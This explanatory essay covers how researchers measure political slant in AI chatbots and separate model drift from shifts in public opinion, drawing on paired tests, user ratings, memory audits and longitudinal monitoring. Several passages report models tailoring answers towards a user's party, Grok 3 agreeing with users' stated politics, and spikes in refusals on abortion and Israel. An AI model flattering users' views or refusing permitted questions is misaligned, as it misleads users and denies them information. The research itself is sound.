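Two answers can be equally helpful and still differ in tone. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, using 50 pairs of subjects they consider political counterparts, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They ask models to argue for and against each subject. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws and movements. A reader who saw only one of these answers might find nothing wrong with it.

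A judge model gives two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues use both because a model can score well on Sentiment Consistency by hedging on everything, or on Helpfulness Consistency by enthusiastically arguing whatever it is told.

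The second score's name is misleading because the score averages helpfulness. A model that gives partial help to everyone gets the same score as one that helps the left fully and the right not at all, so only a score near 100% guarantees consistency.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. For each topic used to train balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer as anchors. It then judged where the trained model's answers fell between them, from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward at 3. The reward was

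reward = balance × helpfulness

so a perfectly balanced answer that was no use to anyone earned nothing. For the other half of the training, helpfulness alone determined the reward. GPT-5.5 judged the final results, which kept the training judge from marking its own work. The last column below comes from Anthropic's paired requests, which the training did not use.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
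|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The improvement on Anthropic's requests is good evidence that the training taught more than the right answers to its own 50 pairs. The scores in the table also depend heavily on how equal treatment is defined, since GPT-5.5 scores 90% for even-handedness and 38% for tone. The grader changed between Grok 4's 96% and Grok 4.3's 53% the following year, so the drop doesn't show how much Grok itself got worse.

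Prompting was less effective than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about the same amount.

The baseline here is the midpoint between the two anchor answers. If Gemini wrote a forceful left-wing answer and a mild right-wing one, the midpoint would lie to the left, and the trained model would learn to treat that point as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The neutral point that Amayuelas and colleagues built from each model's own arguments has the same weakness.

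The choice of counterparts is also debatable. Christianity counts as the right-wing subject and Islam as the left-wing one, although many American Christians vote for Democrats. Someone might also argue that criticising a minority religion calls for extra care, in which case treating both requests identically would be less fair than treating them differently.

### Letting users judge the slant

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, whose questions The Washington Post later used, asked users to judge the slant of models' answers. Their American respondents compared answers by 24 models on 30 topics, making about 18 judgements each. Polarization Research Lab describes the format as head-to-head, so respondents judged each answer alongside another model's answer to the same question.

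Researchers can turn such judgements into a slant score by averaging them, counting −1 for each person who thinks an answer favours Democrats, +1 for each who thinks it favours Republicans and 0 for each who sees no slant. For example, if 50 people out of 100 see a Democratic slant, 15 a Republican one and 35 none, the score is (15 − 50)/100 = −0.35. The zero point comes from the raters' own sense of neutrality. If they had only picked the more left-wing of two answers, the results would rank the models but have no zero point, like Wu's scores for federal agencies.

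Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in seven, with Republicans seeing a stronger slant. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI, at four times Google's level, and second strongest for xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

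The score depends on who the raters are, because Democrats and Republicans differ in how much slant they see. Suppose Democrats rate a model at −0.2 and Republicans rate it at −0.5. With equal numbers of each, the model scores −0.35, but if 80% of the raters are Democrats, it scores −0.26. Norwegian raters might not see a left-wing slant at all.

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People, especially Republicans, then perceived less slant. They also said they trusted the answers more and were more likely to use the model. On the death penalty, a Google model with this instruction produced an answer with strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remained divided. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". Some of the improvement may come from this vocabulary, which can make an answer sound fair even if its arguments haven't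 changed. Researchers could easily test this by adding such words to the original answers without changing anything else.

Hall pointed out that a neutral tone can favour the status quo and that an accurate answer may seem slanted to people. Anthropic, OpenAI, and Phan and colleagues all rely on AI graders, although Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it would take a new comparison with human raters to know whether they can now do so.

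### One user, with and without memory

A team at Princeton compared different answers that ChatGPT gave to the same person. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) is a preliminary report on 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the four days before the November midterms, a browser extension asked each user's ChatGPT account about candidates, the administration, voting and local news. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

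Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers subtracted the ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

Suppose one user's answers score −1 and −1.5 with memory, and 0 and −0.5 without. The four gaps between settings are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. The gap within each setting is 0.5, so the memory effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

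In the real data, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Both shifts are small, and much smaller than those Törnberg and Schimmel produced by telling models outright that the questioner was a conservative Republican.

None of these gaps would change if the judges rated every answer one point too far left, so the design needs no fixed centre. But the project's claim that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant" does need one, because a gap between two answers shows only that they differ. In one of the project's examples, a Republican in Ohio got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory made the answer more neutral on the judges' scale. In another, a Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. Both answers moved towards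 the user's party, but deciding which user got the more slanted answer requires a fixed centre.

Switching memory off also doesn't make answers impersonal, because the model can often still see the user's name and approximate location. The audit could therefore underestimate how much ChatGPT adapts to individual users.

### A pair that stopped matching

Paired tests can go out of date even though they have no scale to recalibrate. For example, a pair might ask a model to explain why Republicans think tariffs are effective, and why Democrats do. In the Chicago Council's 2024 survey, 71% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats called tariffs effective, so each prompt asked about the majority view in a party. A year later, the figures were 78% and 24%, so the prompt about Democrats asked about a minority view.

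An accurate model would now tell the second user that most Democrats disagree. A grader might well find this answer less helpful than the confident one about Republicans, and the pair would then fail. A model with outdated information that still described tariffs as popular among Democrats would pass.

In Anthropic's test, each topic accounts for nine of the 1,350 pairs, or 0.67 percentage points of a model's score. If five topics went out of date and a model failed every pair on them, it would lose 3.3 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place in the 2025 results.

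The designer could repair the pair of prompts by asking why Democrats think tariffs are *ineffective*. The prompts would then match by party again, but they would ask for opposite claims, and one claim may have stronger evidence. Under Anthropic's grading rules, the grader checks arguments for reputable statistics and expert testimony. If one side has more of both, a model can give equally strong answers only by weakening one or padding the other.

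Deciding that a topic has two sides raises the same problem. In 2019, large majorities in both parties supported the school vaccine requirement, so a test designer had little reason to demand an equally good case against it. By 2025, nearly half of Republicans no longer supported it, and the topic would look like an obvious candidate for a pair, even though the medical evidence for the vaccine hadn't weakened.

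Anthropic drew its topics from current American politics and weighted all pairs equally. It suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or another measure of importance, because debates keep shifting. That would keep the test current but would also bring back a survey baseline. OpenAI took many of its topics from the main parties' platforms, which gives the parties some control over what the test covers.

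### Fair to both sides, until it has to choose

The main objection to all the paired tests is that a model can help both sides equally well and still favour one when it has to choose. GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness in the test by Phan and colleagues, yet it gave only the left-leaning position in 80% of its 30-word answers to The Washington Post. Phan and colleagues separately measured their trained model's policy preferences by making it choose between proposals. They describe these preferences as more centrist after training, but still within the same range as before.

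Defenders of paired tests can reply that users seldom force a model to choose. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, roughly 2% of the election conversations. ChatGPT also rarely chose when asked for voting advice. The Princeton team's judges found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on.

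The reply is fairly strong for elections, but the 0.01% leaves out other requests that push the model towards a side, such as asking whether the minimum wage should rise or asking for a one-sentence answer about gun control. A small share can also be a large number of people. If there were 100 million conversations a week (an invented figure), 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for a voting decision.

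Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. The share who wanted help comparing the options or making up their minds was far larger for judicial races and ballot measures than for other contests. Many of these contests have no party labels on the ballot, and voters often know little about them, so a model's lean may have more influence there than in a Senate race.

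## When a score changes, has the model moved or the baseline?

A model's lean is its position minus the baseline's position, so the lean can change even if every answer stays the same. Between an earlier test (1) and a later one (2),

change in lean = (M₂ − M₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where M is the model's position and B is the baseline's. M₂ − M₁ is model drift, and B₂ − B₁ is baseline drift.

The equation assumes that both tests use the same items, scoring key and elicitation. If the researcher changes any of these, it needs a third term:

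change in lean = model drift − baseline drift + effect of the new test

The researcher measures both drifts on the old test. To find the effect of the new test, the researcher subtracts the later model's lean on the old test from its lean on the new one, using the later baseline for both. The table shows three invented cases on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

| Case (invented numbers) | Model | Baseline | Lean | Change in lean |
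|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public moves | 4.5 → 4.5 | 5.0 → 5.6 | −0.5 → −1.1 | 0 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6 |
| Model and public both move left | 4.5 → 4.1 | 5.0 → 4.6 | −0.5 → −0.5 | −0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0 |
| Only the test changes | 4.5 → 4.0 | 5.0 → 5.1 | −0.5 → −1.1 | 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |

In the top row, the model appears to move left although none of its answers has changed. In the middle row, the lean is stable, but users get more left-wing answers than before. In the bottom row, the model and the public would both have scored the same as before on the old questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gives a similar example, in which the same models looked left-wing on a questionnaire and closer to the centre-right on referendums. A researcher who had used the questionnaire one year and the referendums the next would have reported a move to the right.

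A change in lean is also noisier than a single position because it combines four measurements. If each has an independent standard error of 0.1, the change has a standard error of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, so an apparent move of 0.3 could easily be chance.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, which reports the replication of The Washington Post's test, argues that the top row describes recent American politics. It says that until recently most conservatives supported birthright citizenship and opposed annexing Greenland, so a model that still expresses those views now looks more left-wing. This fits Brookings's finding that chatbots other than Grok had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. But neither source measures how far the baseline moved. The baseline also doesn't always move right, as the Democrats' turn against tariffs showed.

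### Frozen, updated and chained baselines

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because what people buy changes along with prices. They can price a fixed basket of goods, update the basket, or link successive baskets. Each method has an equivalent for political tests.

A researcher can freeze the items and the reference year, for example by always comparing models with the American public of 2021. Baseline drift and the effect of a new test are then zero by construction, so the change in lean equals model drift. TrackingAI, a website that publishes monthly averages of chatbots' Political Compass scores, uses this approach. TrackingAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the test's age as an advantage because the questions "have not changed for decades".

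A fixed basket of goods becomes less representative as people stop buying camera film and start buying phones. Likewise, a frozen test still covers old disputes and misses new ones. Using it also requires assuming that each question keeps its meaning, which is false when the policy behind the question changes. The test also can't show whether a model is to the left of the public today.

Updating the reference each year solves that last problem by comparing the 2026 model with the 2026 public. But the difference between two years' results then combines model drift with baseline drift, plus the effect of any changes to the survey questions. The 2022 and 2024 voter scales, for instance, put the same Claude model on opposite sides of the median voter on abortion.

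Chaining estimates drift from the questions that two editions of a survey share, much as roll-call scaling links Congresses through long-serving members. In an invented example, a survey keeps 10 of its 20 questions from 2022 to 2024 and replaces the rest. The public's average rises from 5.0 to 5.6 over all the questions, but only from 4.8 to 5.0 on the shared ones. The chained estimate of baseline drift is therefore 0.2, and the other 0.4 comes from the new questions. If the public's average rises another 0.1 on the questions shared by the 2024 and 2026 editions, the estimate for all four years is 0.3. The researcher calculates the model's drift the same way and subtracts the baseline drift from it.

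This assumes that opinion moved as much on the dropped questions as on the shared ones. Pollsters often drop questions because nearly everyone has come to agree on them, and opinion has moved most on those questions. Errors also build up across links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, five links together have a standard error of 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.22, while a bias of 0.1 in the same direction at each link adds up to 0.5.

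A chained price index may not return to its starting level when prices fall in a sale and then recover. A chained measure of public opinion can have the same problem. Republican approval of trade agreements fell sharply in 2016 and had recovered by 2019. If a survey had dropped the question at the low point and restored it after the recovery, the chained measure would include the fall but not the rise.

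The most informative remedy is to rerun the old model and compare it with the new baseline. In this invented example, the old model is at 4.5 and the new model is at 4.2.

| | 2024 baseline (5.0) | 2026 baseline (5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (4.5) | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| New model (4.2) | −0.8 | −1.4 |

On their own, the published results, −0.5 in 2024 and −1.4 in 2026, show a leftward move of 0.9. The other two cells show that 0.3 of this comes from the new model and 0.6 from the new baseline. Price statisticians make a similar comparison when they price an old washing machine alongside its replacement.

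The method requires the old model to be available and to understand the new questions. A model from 2024 may have to guess what a bill from 2026 would do. Researchers can keep running a model whose weights they have downloaded, but companies retire their commercial models. Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because the earlier conversations had been saved. Researchers can rescore saved answers with a new key or compare them with a new survey, but only on questions that somebody asked at the time.

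### Is ChatGPT moving to the right?

In early 2025, several news outlets reported that ChatGPT was shifting to the right. They were covering a study by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu, who gave the 62 Political Compass propositions to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that the researchers collected 3,000 responses from each model, using three accounts and the default randomness setting. Every version stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but newer ones scored further right. The shift was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds*.

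The propositions, scoring and zero point were all fixed, so the shift was in the models' answers. The shift also covered a shorter and earlier period than the headlines implied. ZME Science names GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 as an earlier version and GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106 as later ones, and the suffixes stand for 13 June and 6 November 2023.

According to Desmarais (2025), in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, the researchers said the shift might come from new training data, interactions with users or updates to the chatbot. They also suggested that it might reflect a change in society's values, but the study can't test this because it has no measure of public opinion. A dated version of the model doesn't learn from its conversations, so users' feedback can affect only later versions, and only if OpenAI trains on it.

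Milder answers could also produce a rightward shift. If a left-leaning model starts to answer "agree" where it used to answer "strongly agree", its score will usually move right, towards zero.

In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) scored GPT-3.5 at −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, and GPT-4 at −5.40 and −4.73. They called the difference negligible. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, the same group (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used several prompts and specified each version by its date, so that they would notice if OpenAI replaced it between tests. Across 4,000 answers, newer versions appeared less left-leaning.

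Other results from the same questionnaire don't show this trend. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that studies of drift usually assume the language of the test doesn't matter. Their later paper, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, added French. In English, its economic scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were almost identical, but in French each newer model was further left than the last. A commenter on the replication essay notes that GPT-5.6 is now the furthest left of the models people have tested on the Political Compass, while GPT-4o is among the most moderate. The claim that ChatGPT is moving right therefore holds for some versions and some ways of asking, but not in general.

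Like the 2025 study, the work by Aksoy and colleagues uses a fixed test to measure model drift and can't detect a change in the public. Testing dated versions also misses part of what users experience, because a company can change a chatbot's system prompt, memory or search tools without changing the underlying model.

### Thirty-six weeks of questions about regulation

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., ICML 2026 workshop) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Each week, the researchers asked them 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right. The drift was larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

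The same change in a model's answers may be described as more hedging or as rightward drift. Suppose a hypothetical model gives left-leaning answers 40% of the time, right-leaning ones 10% of the time and neutral ones otherwise. Its score, right minus left, is −0.30. If half of its left-leaning answers and half of its right-leaning ones become neutral, the score rises to −0.15. The model has moved right on the scale while giving fewer right-leaning answers. Publishing the left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral shares separately would show whether this had happened.

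The study uses a fixed set of questions, so new items can't have affected the scores. But a question about a regulation can still change in meaning when the government adopts or repeals that regulation. The study also has no repeated measure of public opinion, so it can't show whether the models were moving with the public or away from it.

### The 2024 election season

The largest of these studies tracks models' answers over time without placing the models from left to right. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that this produced about 16 million responses.

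The study was designed to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Some questions had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as how a candidate had voted before 2024. Others concerned the campaign itself. Eight of the models had no internet access. The other four did, and three of those were versions of the offline models with a search tool added.

The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it was from the model's average answer to the same question over the whole period:

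distance = 1 − cosine similarity

A distance of 0 means that an answer's list points in the same direction as the average. The measure detects change but not its political direction, since a leftward and a rightward change can leave answers equally far from the average. It uses no political baseline, so baseline drift can't be confused with model drift.

Several models' answers changed abruptly on particular days. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name. Cen and colleagues found no clear explanation for shifts on 3 and 24 September. The 3 September shift affected several models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the researchers had specified a dated version of that model.

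This weakens the case for relying on dated versions, but the companies may not be responsible. It would be odd for two competitors to make unannounced changes on the same day. The researchers also switched to a newer Perplexity model on 3 September, so they may have changed something else in their own software. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not shift that day, which suggests any such change didn't affect every model. If the software was the cause, the shift belongs to the third term of the equation, even though the questions were the same.

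### Updates without an announcement

Companies can change a chatbot without changing its name. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by the last four American administrations from −5 (very harmful in the long run) to +5 (very beneficial). Vasilyev repeated the questions in the ordinary chat interfaces twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026, and found three changes that users would barely have noticed.

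The clearest change came when Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The model's average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell by about a point. The main visible sign of the move was a renamed menu option. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later training cutoff than usual and scored actions as zero about twice as often.

On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5's scores moved towards zero for all four administrations. At the highest effort setting, the model scored 14.3% of actions as zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release. Anthropic had not changed its published system prompt for the model, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

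On average, every configuration scored the actions of Barack Obama and Joe Biden as beneficial and those of both Trump administrations as harmful. If a researcher had measured lean as the gap between Democratic and Republican presidents, Opus 5 would have seemed to move towards the centre for a few days and then back. A single test that week would have been misleading. The study uses a fixed list of actions, which keeps new items out of the comparison, but it has no human baseline.

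Even a correct measure of model drift can hide changes that cancel out. The New York Times tested Grok over several updates in 2025. According to FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved right by July, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues.

Changes can also cancel out across users. In Timoneda's study, simulated users revealed their politics in conversation and then asked Grok about abortion. Answers were scored from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10. In February 2026, Grok 3 rarely took a position. When it did, it agreed with the user, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. In July, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but gave strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. Yet the overall average,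 with refusals counted as 5, moved only from 5.10 to 4.72.

### Training cutoffs and web search

A model without web access has no information about politics after the end of its training data. By 3 September 2024, Kamala Harris had been the Democratic nominee for about a month, but after that date a typical answer from the offline Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still that "it's not confirmed that Harris and Trump will be the nominees".

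An old training cutoff can affect a model's measured lean as well as its factual accuracy. A model whose data end in 2024 may describe Democrats as fairly friendly to tariffs, because most of them called tariffs effective that year. If a test asks the model to answer as a Democrat, the model may give the views of 2024 Democrats, and researchers who compare those answers with the views of today's Democrats will count the difference as political. When a newer model replaces this one, some of the apparent drift will come from more recent information. Researchers could check for this by asking both models what each party currently supports and scoring those answers separately.

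Web search makes a model more current but harder to measure consistently, because its answers can change with the news even when its weights don't. Rerunning an old model with search on doesn't recreate its old answers, because it now searches today's web.

Testing a model with and without search helps separate the two influences. In the election study, GPT-4o with search shifted around 11 October but GPT-4o without search did not, which suggests that the search results or the search software caused the shift. The comparison failed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the researchers limited answers to 128 tokens to save money. Many of the answers with search were cut off before reaching the point, which made them look more alike than they were.

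### The proposal for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, propose replacing occasional studies with systems that question models daily or weekly and save the answers. The article, published in August by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives four reasons. Models change often and their answers disappear, so nobody can later find out what a chatbot would have told voters a year earlier. Models also run inside larger products with their own filters, and they increasingly adapt to each user.

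Metaxa and Engler use their own system, AI Watchman, to query language models about hundreds of topics every week. Its early results suggest that GPT-4.1 began refusing more questions related to Israel in August 2025. A month later, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and its refusals returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler accept that the timing doesn't prove a cause.

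Some apparent changes will be due to chance because the system makes so many comparisons. If it tracked 300 topics for a year and flagged any weekly change that would occur by chance 1% of the time, it would make 300 × 52 = 15,600 comparisons and raise about 156 false alarms. Researchers could reduce these by requiring a change to persist for several weeks, but they would then miss short episodes like the one they reported for abortion.

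Cost is another obstacle. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Running 300 prompts 20 times each every week would produce 312,000 answers per model per year. The election study, which lasted less than four months, cost its researchers about $33,500, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer cheaper research access, and foundations and universities to build shared systems. They also want a future administration to fund the work through the National Science Foundation, and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they study.

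Monitoring of this kind would measure model drift much better than any study so far, but it would not measure baseline drift. That would require asking the public the same questions at regular intervals, with the same wording and answer options. The surveys don't need to be weekly, because public opinion usually changes over months or years. Some could also be done later. If the monitoring system saves the models' complete answers, a researcher in 2030 could compare them with the public's answers that year, even if the companies have retired the models.
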